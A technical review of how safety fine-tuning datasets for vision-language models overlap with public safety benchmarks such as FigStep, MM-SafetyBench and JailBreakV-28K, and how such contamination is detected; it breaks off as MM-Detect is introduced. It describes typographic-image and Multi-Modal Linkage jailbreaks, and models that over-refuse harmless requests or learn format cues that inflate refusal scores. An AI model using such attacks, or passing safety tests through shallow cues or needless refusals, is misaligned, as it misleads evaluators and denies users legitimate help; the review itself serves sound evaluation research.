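# Contamination of public multimodal safety benchmarks through safety fine-tuning data

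## Multimodal safety benchmarks and what counts as contamination

A multimodal safety benchmark is a fixed collection of harmful requests, each consisting of an image and some text, that researchers use to test whether an AI model refuses. Developers need similar collections to train their models to refuse. Many collections of both kinds are public, some draw on the same attacks and seed questions, and occasionally a training set and a test set are the same files. A model trained on a benchmark's requests, or similar ones, may refuse all of the benchmark's requests and still answer an unfamiliar harmful request. Machine learning researchers call the general problem benchmark contamination, or data contamination.

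### How a vision-language model learns to refuse

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design as three parts in sequence. An image encoder turns the picture into numerical vectors. A connector converts these vectors into the space that a language model uses for words. The language model, or text backbone, reads the converted picture along with the user's words and writes the reply.

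The backbone is usually an off-the-shelf chat model already trained to refuse harmful text requests. Developers who attach an image encoder choose how much of the combined model to train further. MiniGPT-4's training updated only the connector, while LLaVA's later updated the language model as well. This training teaches the model to understand images, and refusals learned from text often fail to carry over to them. Gong and colleagues plotted the internal representations of harmful and harmless questions in a LLaVA and a MiniGPT-4 model. The two kinds of question formed separate groups when typed but overlapped when written inside images. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2025) examined attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, and found that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave a lot of it to a dangerous word but little to a picture of the same dangerous object.

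Safety fine-tuning is the most direct way to correct a model's unsafe answers. Developers collect harmful image-and-text requests, pair each with a refusal or other safe answer, and train the model further to assign higher probability to each word of the safe answer. They usually mix in harmless requests with ordinary answers so that the model stays useful for other tasks. VLGuard, a public dataset of this kind, has about 2,000 unsafe examples and 1,000 harmless ones. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that VLGuard's safe answers are mostly short refusals that open with "I'm sorry".

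### Three test sets

FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and JailBreakV-28K are old for the field, but the newer benchmark *MMJailBench* (2026) still lists all three among its predecessors. Their main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully, so a lower ASR is safer.

Gong and colleagues built the FigStep test from 500 questions. They had GPT-4 write 50 on each of ten topics that the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta forbid, then checked the questions by hand. They reworded each question as a statement and turned it into a typographic image, which shows the request as black text on a white background. The model receives every image with the same short text prompt, which is harmless on its own. The question set is called SafeBench, but later papers tend to call the whole test FigStep. Across six open models, the attack success rate (ASR)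 averaged 82.5%, compared with 44.8% when the researchers typed the questions instead.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built the 5,040 image-question pairs in *MM-SafetyBench* from 1,680 questions that GPT-4 wrote for 13 scenarios, from illegal activity to health advice. They turned each question's key phrase into three images: a picture generated by Stable Diffusion, a typographic image showing the phrase as text, and the picture with the text underneath. They then reworded the question to refer to the image instead of using the key phrase. An item whose text still reveals the harm has a flaw called visual leakage. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over scenarios was 41.0% with typed questions, 71.5% with typographic images and 72.1% with the combined images.

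Five of the 13 scenarios, with 708 of the 1,680 questions, do not involve plainly harmful requests. They cover political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice. Liu and colleagues count an answer in these scenarios as unsafe if the model expresses a political opinion, or gives professional advice without a disclaimer and a warning.

JailBreakV-28K is larger and more mixed. In *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) assembled 2,000 harmful questions under 16 safety policies. They produced a little under half themselves and took the rest from existing collections, including AdvBench, BeaverTails and Anthropic's hh-rlhf. They then applied known text jailbreaks (rewordings or additions that get a language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse) and tested the results on eight language models. Of 89,940 attack prompts, they kept the 5,000 that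 worked on the most models. They made 20,000 items by pairing each prompt with a blank image, random noise, an unrelated photograph and a generated picture on the topic. The other 8,000 items put the questions into the FigStep and MM-SafetyBench formats. More than two thirds of the benchmark therefore consists of text attacks with an image attached, and the rest uses attack formats that were already public.

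### What the scores count

The attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on who judges the answers and how many tries the attacker gets. Gong and colleagues read 66,000 responses themselves and counted an attack as successful if any of five tries worked. On a 50-question subset, going from one try to five raised the ASR from 82% to 92% for their LLaVA model and from about 60% to 90% for their MiniGPT-4 model. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, after finding it about as good as three human reviewers. Luo and colleagues used Llama Guard, a language model that labels responses as harmful or not.

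Attack success rates (ASR) can vary widely between set-ups. LLaVA-1.5-7B has an ASR of 84% on FigStep in the original paper but 8.35% on the FigStep portion of JailBreakV-28K. The questions also differ, so the judge and the number of tries may not explain the whole gap, but a gap of this size would exceed most contamination effects. Comparisons of old and new items therefore have to use the same judge and number of tries.

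A model can also have a low ASR without refusing anything. CogVLM, one of the six models in the FigStep study, had an ASR of only 8.2% on typed questions, but Gong and colleagues read its answers and found that it mostly failed to understand the questions. Its ASR was 87% with the typographic images, which it could follow. Liu and colleagues saw the same thing in other models, so they also report a refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model declines at the start of its reply. Ideally the ASR is low and the refusal rate is high, but none of their 12 models had both.

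The opposite failure is over-refusal, which *OR-Bench* (2024) defines as declining to help even when a safe and plausible answer exists. One of its examples is a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. Researchers measure over-refusal by counting refusals on a set of safe prompts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest, a similar set, and counts both direct and indirect refusals. *MOSSBench* (2024) tests over-refusal on prompts with images. A low ASR is hard to interpret without a measure of over-refusal, and *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of safety benchmarks that rely on a single dimension.

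### Five degrees of contact

Training data can resemble test data to varying degrees, and at the extreme the items are identical. *SafeCoT* (2025), a method that fine-tunes models to reason briefly about safety, included all 1,680 samples of MM-SafetyBench in its safety data and split its data into 90% for fine-tuning and 10% for evaluation. This keeps training and test items separate within that project, but anyone who later ran the resulting model on the full public benchmark would be testing it largely on requests it had trained on. Such overlap can also be unintentional. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy new benchmarks into repositories, forums and derivative datasets, where the next training run may pick them up.

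Near copies are the next degree of contamination, and MM-SafetyBench contains them by design because each question comes with three images. If a developer sets aside a random 10% of the 5,040 question-image pairs for testing and trains on the rest, the chance that a test pair's two near copies also land in the test portion is about 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Around 99% of the test pairs would therefore have a near copy in training. Keeping all the pairs for a question in the same portion avoids this. Reworded questions are near copies too. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval, a programming test, in a public fine-tuning set.

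A benchmark and a training set can also share sources. Some of the questions in JailBreakV-28K come from hh-rlhf and BeaverTails, which exist to make language models safer. A developer could train on hh-rlhf, never open a JailBreakV file, and still test the model on questions from the same source. How closely the questions match varies, because Luo and colleagues reworded some and not others. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan in which one of the most prevalent kinds of leakage was having samples from a common source in both the training and test sets.

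Training on a benchmark's training split and testing on its test split is a looser form of contact, and it is standard practice. Ding and colleagues did this with their Multi-Image Safety dataset, which has about 4,000 training items and 2,185 test items. They made the test harder than a random split would by putting items with dangerous wording in the training set and items with neutral wording in the test set. But the same models and pipeline generated most of both sets.

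Finally, training and test data may share only the attack format. The FigStep portion of JailBreakV-28K has new questions in FigStep's layout. A model trained on FigStep images might refuse these because it detects the harmful request, or because of format overfitting, meaning it has learned to refuse any black text on a white background.

Which of these deserve the name contamination? Researchers disagree, mainly because some define the word by its cause and others by its effect.

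*From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) takes a narrow causal view of contamination, separating leakage of individual test items from relatedness between tasks. It checks for leakage with exact matching, overlap of 13 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words), and a comparison of meaning. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, use a broader definition and classify contamination by the remedy that fails against it. Contamination is direct if the item reaches the training data in any form, including paraphrase, derivative if the model is exposed to the material the item came from, and distributional if it is exposed to the item's pattern. Two further types cover events that resolve a question after it was written and answers a model finds during the test, but these matter less for refusal tests, which have no answer to look up. Keeping a test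 set private stops only direct contamination, so a private set of typographic images would still have a familiar format.

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, drop the cause altogether. They call a model contaminated if it does better on a benchmark than its performance on a similar reference benchmark would predict. In symbols, a model M is δ-contaminated on a benchmark D if

S_D(M) − H(S_ref(M)) > δ

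where S_D and S_ref are its scores on the benchmark and on the reference, and H converts a reference score into an expected benchmark score, using a group of other models to correct for difficulty. In their illustration a model gets 60% on the reference, which predicts 37% on the benchmark. It actually gets 72%, so the inflation is 35 points. The reference can be a rewording of the same items, new items from the same distribution, or a different benchmark for the same task. Dekoninck and colleagues regard a gap on reworded items as the worst kind, and a gap that appears only on a different benchmark as by far the mildest.

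This definition is useful because it focuses on the effect, which is what users of a score care about. But it can miss contamination in refusal tests. A model that refuses everything gets full marks on both old and new items, so it shows no gap and is classed as uncontaminated. The causal definitions have the opposite weakness, since they can count an overlap as contamination even when it doesn't change the score.

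There is good evidence on near copies, though it comes from other fields. Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned models on items with the same content as test items but different wording. Accuracy rose by up to 22 percentage points on other, held-out items of the same benchmark, but the gains mostly did not extend to related benchmarks. Training on items that only had similar embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) produced no such gain. Refusals may behave differently, but it would be odd to decide that a near copy isn't contamination just because a string search misses it.

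It seems best to reserve "contamination", or more fully "item contamination", for identical items and near copies. Shared sources are grounds for suspicion, and "source overlap" describes them without implying that individual items match. Using a benchmark's own training split is not contamination as long as the paper presents the result as performance on requests of that kind rather than as safety in general. A shared attack format is not contamination either, because developers ought to train against known attacks. It becomes a problem only if the model's refusals depend on the format, and finding that out requires testing formats that were absent from training.

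### Why refusal scores are easy to inflate

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) uses the term "refusal benchmarks" for sets of harmful questions to which refusal is the only safe response. A model that always refuses scores 100% on such a benchmark, while a model that always picks the same letter on a four-option knowledge test gets about a quarter of the questions right. To gain from leaked knowledge questions, a model has to store the answer to each one or at least learn something about the subject, but it can gain on a refusal benchmark by learning even a crude cue for when to refuse.

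*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on clean data plus three full repetitions of six mathematics and science benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for one fine-tuned on clean data only, so it still got nearly half the test wrong after seeing all of it three times. Liu and colleagues, without any training, added a brief instruction to refuse unsafe questions, and the ASR of LLaVA-1.5-7B on a small version of MM-SafetyBench dropped from 77.3% to 15.7%. The models and tasks differ, and a safety instruction is not contamination, but the comparison suggests that a model has to learn very little for its refusal score to change a lot.

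Depending on a benchmark's mix of scenarios, a model can greatly improve its average score by learning to handle only some of them. With the combined images, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an ASR above 96% in each of the five political and professional-advice scenarios of MM-SafetyBench. If it learned to answer all of those prompts with a stock disclaimer or by politely declining to comment, its average ASR would fall from 72% to 34%, even if it refused no more requests for help with fraud or violence than before.

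Ding and colleagues give a more direct example of a crude cue. After they fine-tuned InternVL2.5-8B on VLGuard, its ASR on FigStep fell from 38.8% to zero. The fine-tuned model also refused 48.7% of harmless instructions when they came with a blank white image, compared with 38.0% when there was no image. At least part of the drop in FigStep ASR may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse when an image is present, which could arise without any FigStep items leaking into the training data.

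An over-refusal test will catch a model like this one, but it may well miss a narrower pattern of refusal. A model that refuses only the exact FigStep layout would still answer harmless questions about ordinary photographs, and would look both safe and helpful until someone changed the layout. The ease of learning refusal also helps developers, since a few thousand examples might teach a model to refuse in a way that generalises, but the score on the familiar benchmark looks the same whether the model has learned this or only the layout.

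### The arithmetic of a mixed score

Suppose that a share c of a benchmark's items was in the training data. The score is then a weighted average:

observed refusal = c × (refusal on seen items) + (1 − c) × (refusal on new items)

In a hypothetical example, half the items were in training (c = 0.5), and the model refuses 99% of those and 60% of new ones. The observed refusal rate is 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 60% = 79.5%. This overstates the rate on new items, which is the one that matters, by 19.5 percentage points, or c times the gap between 99% and 60%. A reader who sees only the 79.5% would guess that the model lets through about one new harmful request in five, when it lets through two in five.

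Using the formula to work backwards from an observed refusal rate gives more worrying results. The table, also illustrative, keeps refusal on seen items at 99% and shows what an observed rate of 79.5% would imply for new items.

| Share of items seen in training | Implied refusal on new items |
|---|---|
| 0% | 79.5% |
| 25% | 73% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 21% |

Outsiders seldom know which row they are in. *SDEval* (2025) notes that many developers of multimodal models keep their training data to themselves.

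*Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) made a similar calculation, simulating a translation score at different contaminated shares. The score was 40.2 on a fully clean test, 46.5 with 32% of the items contaminated, and 77.9 with all of them contaminated. An earlier reported result of 61.5 would have required far more contamination than the 32% found in the released test set. The translation score does not rise linearly with the contaminated share because it is calculated over the whole text. A refusal rate is an average over items, so the formula holds exactly for refusals.

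The sorting of items into "seen" and "new" can go wrong. If a model has learned the benchmark's format, or has trained on near copies that a string search missed, its refusal rate also rises on the items labeled new. The measured value of c might then be zero and the refusal rate on the benchmark 95%, while the model still complies with 40% of harmful requests in an unfamiliar form. The refusal rate for new items therefore has to be measured on requests created outside the benchmark's pipeline.

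## Documented reuse of public safety data

Determining which requests are new to a model requires tracing its training data to its sources. This is often possible for public safety datasets because researchers usually name the datasets they combine into a training mixture. Most documented reuse involves training splits and shared sources. Clear cases of training on test items are rare, though some researchers describe their data too vaguely to rule it out.

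### Datasets with a training part and a test part

VLGuard, introduced by Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, has a training set and a test set. Its images come from five existing collections: Privacy Alert, Hateful Memes, Harmful Political Memes, the Harmful Object Dataset and Bad Ads. The researchers gave every image to GPT-4V with the same prompt. If GPT-4V labeled an image harmful, it generated one instruction about the image and an answer explaining the harm. For a harmless image, it generated a safe instruction and a harmful one, with an answer to each.

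The training set has 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless images. With one instruction-answer pair for each harmful image and two for each harmless image, that makes 3,023 pairs. The test set has 442 harmful and 558 harmless images, which make 1,558 pairs. Zong and colleagues kept the source collections' division into training and test images, so no image should be in both sets unless a collection contains duplicates. Still, the two sets have the same kinds of picture, and GPT-4V wrote all the instructions from one prompt. A model that learns how GPT-4V tends to phrase a harmful instruction about a meme would do better on the test set, but might not do better on other data.

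Zong and colleagues recommended VLGuard for testing existing models and urged developers to add it to the training of future ones. If a developer does so, the VLGuard test set becomes a held-out split of the training data instead of an independent test. Readers of the developer's results can't tell whether this has happened unless the developer says so.

SPA-VL is about 30 times larger. Each request in it comes with a better and a worse answer, and training on this preference data makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. To build *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched LAION-5B, a very large collection of web images, for pictures matching 53 narrow categories of harm. Gemini wrote an easy question about each picture, then reworked it into a harder question and a statement. The dataset has 93,258 training samples, 7,000 validation samples and two test sets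 of 265 samples each. One test set, HarmEval, tests safety with five questions per category, and the other tests helpfulness.

The three prompts for an SPA-VL image are near copies of one another, like the three images for an MM-SafetyBench question, so any new split should keep them together. The training set has 93,258 prompts for 31,894 images, so more than 90% of the images must have kept all three prompts.

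BeaverTails-V has even more prompts per image. To build it, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Safe RLHF-V*) retrieved harmful images from Yandex using keywords that GPT-4 suggested. Ovis1.6-Gemma2-9B, an open vision-language model, then wrote eight prompts for each image. The dataset has about 32,000 prompts, which implies roughly 4,000 images.

Later papers use different names for what is probably the same held-out part of BeaverTails-V. *SaFeR-VLM* (2025) lists 27,390 training samples and 560 validation samples. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) lists about 30,000 training examples and about 590 test examples, with 28 to 30 in most of the 20 categories. With 28 examples in each category, the total would be 560, the same as the validation set in *SaFeR-VLM*.

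The name matters because developers treat validation and test items differently. *SaFeR-VLM* uses 300 of the 560 validation samples for model selection, which usually means saving several versions of a model during training and keeping the one with the best score. This favors versions that happen to score well on those samples, though it doesn't train the model on them. Suppose five versions all have a true ASR of 10%. With 300 samples, the measured ASR has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the best of the five would look about 2 points safer than it is. A later test on all 560 samples would understate its ASR by about 1 point. The effect would normally be even smaller because the versions would make many of the same mistakes, so it is minor compared with training on the items.

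*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* also tests on MM-SafetyBench, a second benchmark from a different pipeline, which makes the results easier to trust. The paper calls this benchmark independent, which seems fair with respect to the fine-tuning data. Different models wrote the questions in the two datasets, and the images in one came from a search engine, while those in the other came mostly from an image generator.

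### What later mixtures took

*PRISM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains a model to examine the question, the image and the combination of the two before it replies. The researchers collected harmful requests from all three datasets, taking 100 items from each category of the BeaverTails-V training split, all the VLGuard training items labeled unsafe, and 1,000 random items from the SPA-VL validation set. They generated about 3,000 more using Multi-Modal Linkage, a published attack that hides a request so that neither the text nor the image reveals it alone, which brought the total to about 7,000.

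Li and colleagues report that about 1,000 pairs came from VLGuard, half as many as their description suggests. Zong and colleagues count 2,000 unsafe pairs in the VLGuard training set, of which 977 have a harmful image and 1,023 have a harmful instruction about a harmless image. Li and colleagues say they chose VLGuard for its coverage of visual violations, so they probably took only the pairs with harmful images. If so, the test pairs with harmful images would resemble a PRISM model's training data more closely than those with harmful instructions.

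Some of the 7,000 items never reached the final training data, so an item's presence in the original pool does not prove that the model trained on it. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write safety reasoning for 5,000 of the items, and about 3,000 of the results passed their checks. They added 3,000 harmless examples and used the combined set for supervised fine-tuning. They used the remaining 2,000 or so harmful items as queries for a second stage of training, on preferences.

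Li and colleagues tested PRISM on JailBreakV-28K, VLBreakBench (a set of attacks that Gemini generated) and Ding and colleagues' Multi-Image Safety dataset (MIS). None of these contains SPA-VL's validation items unchanged, so it makes little difference to these tests that the 1,000 SPA-VL items came from the validation set rather than the training set. It would matter if someone later ran a PRISM model on the SPA-VL validation set and assumed that the model had not been trained on any of the items, because one in seven could have been in training.

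The 3,000 generated items may matter more for PRISM's own results. In an example from the paper, the image shows a title above an empty numbered list. FigStep uses the same basic layout, although the example has white text on black and replaces some of the words. Part of JailBreakV-28K uses the FigStep format, so PRISM's training data probably made that part of the test more familiar. The overlap is in format, not items, but it makes the result on that part weaker evidence of how PRISM performs on unfamiliar attacks.

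In *Think in Safety*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) paired existing requests with new answers. They selected items from VLGuard and SPA-VL and had Qwen2.5-VL-72B describe the images. DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, received each description with the question, the original answer and a set of safety rules, and wrote out the reasoning that should lead to the answer. DeepSeek-V3 and human annotators filtered the results. Lou and colleagues also had to replace some of SPA-VL's preferred answers because they were unsafe. The automatic judge that Zhang and colleagues used for SPA-VL had already rated 11.7% of the preferred answers in the training set as unsafe.

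Lou and colleagues name the two source datasets for Think-in-Safety but not the splits they used. For VLGuard, the item counts suggest they used the training set. The finished dataset has 4,394 items, but the listed categories add up to only 3,417. The difference, 977, is also the size of the category labeled "safe". The total comes out right if these are 977 VLGuard images that each have a safe and an unsafe question, and Lou and colleagues do mention including such pairs. The VLGuard test set has only 558 images of this kind, so at least 419 would have to come from the training set. Probably all of them did, because Zong and colleagues also report a group of 977 images in the training set. They describe those images as the harmful ones, so one of the two papers may have its labels reversed.

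Lou and colleagues' tests don't depend on the answer, since they used FigStep, MM-SafetyBench, JailBreakV-28K and two other benchmarks from outside VLGuard and SPA-VL. The answer would matter for a test on VLGuard itself. The reuse is also harder to find because a search for whole training examples would miss items that keep the original image and question but have a new response.

Two other mixtures use only training splits. The *SaFeR-VLM* pool contains 159,049 samples before filtering, made up of the SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V training splits plus 38,401 training samples from Align-Anything, a more general preference dataset. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026) samples from the same two safety training splits and adds training items from Hateful Memes, one of VLGuard's image sources. A developer can therefore train on some of VLGuard's images without downloading VLGuard. Zong and colleagues kept the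 original Hateful Memes splits, so the added memes may include images from VLGuard's training set but should not include any from its test set.

### Benchmarks as raw material

Researchers also make training data from test sets. Ding and colleagues built MIS from seven existing safety datasets, including MM-SafetyBench, SPA-VL and AdvBench, a text-only set of harmful instructions. They used models to identify the dangerous elements in the questions and images. Qwen2.5-72B then wrote new harmful questions, each involving two objects related to one of these elements. It toned down the wording and replaced the objects' names with references to two images, which Stable Diffusion generated.

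This process produces new items, but MM-SafetyBench has no training split, so any element taken from it came from a test item. Ding and colleagues then used MM-SafetyBench as one of the tests for models fine-tuned on MIS. This link matters more if the elements were specific. An element such as "a weapon" would appear in almost any safety dataset, whereas a detailed scenario could carry over much of the original test item. Source overlap is the right name for this link, although Angulo and colleagues would probably class it as derivative contamination.

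The shared sources slightly complicate comparisons between training sets. Lou and colleagues compared Think-in-Safety with the MIS training set on several benchmarks, including MM-SafetyBench. Only the models trained on MIS had a documented connection to that benchmark, which could have given them a small advantage. Li and colleagues describe MIS as an out-of-distribution test for PRISM, meaning one that differs in kind from the training data. This is true of the format, since each MIS request has two images, but both datasets draw on SPA-VL.

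A new dataset can also reuse images without their original questions. *SGM* (2025) describes MM-TOXIC-QA, part of which uses images from the most harmful BeaverTails-V items with the original text removed. This part has 983 toxic and 983 non-toxic pairs. The held-out part of BeaverTails-V has fewer than 600 items, so many of the images probably come from its training split. If so, a model trained on BeaverTails-V would have already seen those images, though with different questions.

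GPT-4 wrote FigStep's questions, and none are documented as coming from a text safety dataset, though some may resemble existing questions because the forbidden topics are fairly standard. More than half of JailBreakV-28K's questions come from text datasets such as BeaverTails. A developer may have trained a vision-language model's text backbone on some of these datasets before anyone attached an image encoder, and the paper on the finished model might not mention it.

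Despite its name, BeaverTails-V does not contaminate JailBreakV-28K in this way, because its prompts are new. Ovis wrote them to fit the images, though Ji and colleagues took inspiration for their harm categories from text safety datasets.

### Test items in training data

Of the mixtures discussed so far, only SafeCoT clearly contains published items from a test-only benchmark, MM-SafetyBench. Li and colleagues and the two SaFeR papers name only training or validation splits for SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V, and Ding and colleagues wrote new items. This is reassuring about those mixtures but is little evidence of how common the practice is, because researchers who trained on test items would have a reason not to disclose it if they did so knowingly and would not know to report it if they did so by accident.

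In *MSR-Align*, Xia, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of safety reasoning from BeaverTails-V and a second source, fine-tuned models on it, and used BeaverTails-V as one of their three safety benchmarks. They don't specify which split they used for training or evaluation, so this case is less certain. If they took training items only from the training split and tested on the held-out part, they followed standard practice. If they sampled from the whole of BeaverTails-V, some test items could have ended up in the training data.

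The number of held-out items in the training data would depend on the size of MSR-Align, which Xia and colleagues give as 1,000 samples in one place and 11,930 in another. In the worst case, all 11,930 were drawn at random from BeaverTails-V's roughly 32,000 prompts, and about 37% of the held-out items would have been in training. With 1,000 samples, the figure would be about 3%. Xia and colleagues also trained for 100 passes over the data, which would give a model many chances to memorize any test items it contained. There is no evidence that this happened, but their result on BeaverTails-V is hard to interpret without knowing the splits.

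The table classifies the main links as "stated" or "inferred". A link is stated if the researchers describe it or name the source on both sides, and inferred if it follows from item counts or an example.

| Training data | What it shares or reuses | Type of link | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCoT | MM-SafetyBench | Test items | Stated |
| PRISM | SPA-VL | Validation items | Stated |
| *SaFeR-VLM* | BeaverTails-V, for model selection only | Validation items | Stated |
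| PRISM | VLGuard and BeaverTails-V | Training split | Stated |
| *SaFeR-VLM* and *SaFeR-ToolKit* | SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V | Training split | Stated |
| Think-in-Safety | VLGuard | Training split | Inferred |
| Think-in-Safety | SPA-VL | Split unknown | Reuse stated |
| MSR-Align | BeaverTails-V | Split unknown | Reuse stated |
| VLGuard training set | Image collections and prompt of the VLGuard test set | Shared source | Stated |
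| *SaFeR-ToolKit* | Hateful Memes, also a source for VLGuard | Shared source | Stated |
| MIS training set | Elements from MM-SafetyBench, AdvBench and others | Shared source | Stated |
| hh-rlhf and BeaverTails (text only) | Questions in JailBreakV-28K | Shared source | Stated |
| PRISM | Multi-Modal Linkage attack | Format | Stated |
| PRISM | FigStep layout, also in JailBreakV-28K | Format | Inferred |

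### What model developers disclose

All these mixtures are for fine-tuning existing models. For example, Li and colleagues applied PRISM to Qwen2-VL, and Lou and colleagues fine-tuned R1-Onevision, which another team had built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A complete history would also include the safety data that the original developers used, which is much more poorly documented.

Zong and colleagues proposed either mixing VLGuard into a model's original training data or fine-tuning the finished model on it. In 2025, Ding and colleagues tried both methods on LLaVA-1.5, but they could only fine-tune Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.5 because they had no access to those models' original training data. Both models have openly available weights, so a model can be "open" in the usual sense while its training data remains unknown. This example concerns access to whole training sets, and a developer might still describe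 its safety data in outline without releasing it. The example also doesn't show what the makers of later models have disclosed.

Outsiders can check much more when they have access to the data. Zong and colleagues ran Llama Guard on LLaVA-1.5's training data and flagged 247 unsafe samples, including jailbreak prompts. They then removed those samples and retrained the model to see how much its safety improved. Someone with the same access could search for VLGuard or MM-SafetyBench items instead.

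A general description of the training data would not be enough to judge a VLGuard score, because safety sets can be a tiny share of that data. When Zong and colleagues mixed VLGuard into the original training data, it made up 0.3% of the data for that stage of LLaVA-1.5's training and 0.1% for MiniGPT-v2, but it still changed how often the models refused. A developer could publish a fairly detailed breakdown of its data by type and omit a component this small without anyone noticing. Readers need to know whether the developer used VLGuard and, if so, which split.

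Even a full list of a model's training datasets could miss influence from other models. InternVL2.5-78B generated the safe answers in the MIS training set, and Ding and colleagues used that set to fine-tune several smaller models. If the developers of InternVL2.5 had trained it on VLGuard, some of the resulting refusal behavior could have passed into those answers and then into the smaller models, without any VLGuard item appearing in MIS. It is unknown whether this happened, and finding out would require the training records of both the model that generated the answers and the model under test.

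## Searching for leaked test items

Many descriptions of training data are too vague to show whether it includes a benchmark's items, so researchers also look for the items themselves. Developers who have the training data can search it for overlap with the benchmark. Outsiders usually can't, so they test the model for signs that it has memorized benchmark items. Most of these tests are designed for questions with one correct answer. They work poorly for harmful requests, because a refusal is still correct after most changes to the request.

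### Overlap with the training data

A search for identical text is quick but misses slightly edited items. To catch these, researchers usually compare n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. In *M3OPD-Reasoner*, Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2026) used 13-grams and several image checks to clean the data for a new vision-language model. They had about 1.5 million training examples from public datasets and planned to test the model on 21 public benchmarks, so they removed every training example that matched a benchmark item.

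In the text search, a training example matches a benchmark question if its question is identical after normalization, which usually means ignoring capitals, spacing and punctuation. It also matches if it contains at least half of the benchmark question's 13-grams. N-grams that occur in more than 20 training examples count as templates, and a match that relies on them needs 90% overlap. The search skips questions shorter than 50 characters.

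These rules are easy to evade, even by accident. A 20-word question contains eight 13-grams, and all eight include the tenth word, so replacing that word removes every match. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a search that would do better here. The developers compared 8-grams with 208 benchmarks, and five of the question's thirteen 8-grams would survive the same edit. Shorter n-grams also produce more accidental matches, which is presumably why the developers gave rare n-grams more weight and required a closer match for short items. They say their search still won't find a paraphrased or translated item.

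Nguyen and colleagues first compared images by file hash, a short code computed from a file's exact contents. Saving a picture again at a different quality changes its file hash completely, so they also used perceptual hashes, which summarize what a picture looks like. A common version shrinks the picture to a small gray square and records its coarse pattern of light and dark as 64 bits, so similar pictures get similar codes. Nguyen and colleagues treated two images as a possible match if their 64-bit hashes differed in at most 4 bits, then confirmed the match if their more detailed 256-bit hashes differed in at most 10. The second check probably helps with charts and documents, many of which look alike at low resolution.

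An example was removed if either its text or an image matched. This rule would catch reuse like that in Think-in-Safety, where only the answers are new.

The search removed 203 examples (roughly 0.015%) from the supervised fine-tuning data, leaving about 1.35 million, and 1,024 (roughly 0.5%) from the reinforcement learning data, leaving about 193,000. Of the 1,024, 592 were video questions. The highest removal rate in *K2-Horizon* is 0.026%. Because these rates are shares of the training data, they can be low even when much of a benchmark matched, and test scores depend on how much of the benchmark matched. If all 500 FigStep items were among 1.35 million training examples, they would make up only 0.04% of them.

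Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-MM-R1*, used a similar search on about 189,000 training examples. They removed texts with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8 to any test question, meaning that the two texts shared more than 80% of all the fragments found in either. They estimated this with MinHash, which avoids comparing every pair in full, and used perceptual hashes for the images. They acknowledge that some semantic contamination could remain. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this limit on text benchmarks. They found training examples with the same meaning as a test item and ran published cleaning procedures on them, which removed few of these duplicates.

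Searching by meaning instead of wording finds more matches, but some of them aren't copies. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) compared embeddings of benchmark images with those of 1.85 million figures from medical papers. In SLAKE, a set of questions about medical scans, 19.8% of images had an extremely close neighbor according to one image encoder and 4.2% according to another. They inspected 20 flagged images and found scans of the same type, taken from the same angle, but of different patients, with at most one possible duplicate. Anyone relying on a distance threshold alone would have mistaken this source overlap for item contamination.

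Searches for safety benchmark items would run into more problems like this. Every FigStep item has the same text prompt, so a text search that includes the prompt would match any training example in the FigStep format, even one with a new question in the image. Only the images distinguish the questions, but they all show black text on white in the same layout, so a coarse hash might confuse two different requests or miss the same request in another font. Transcribing the text in the images and searching the transcriptions would be more reliable. In MM-SafetyBench, the generated picture and the typographic image for one question look nothing alike, so a hash of one won't find the other. A search for its items should also include the original typed questions.

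*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that the next web crawl may contaminate a benchmark that tests clean today. It recommends that an audit record the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training-data cutoff, along with how the researchers calibrated their detector and checked for false positives.

### MM-Detect: small changes that shouldn't matter

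Researchers who lack the training data can change a test item in a way that should make no difference and see whether the model does worse. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (Song, Lai and colleagues, 2024) introduces two such tests for vision-language models, together called MM-Detect.

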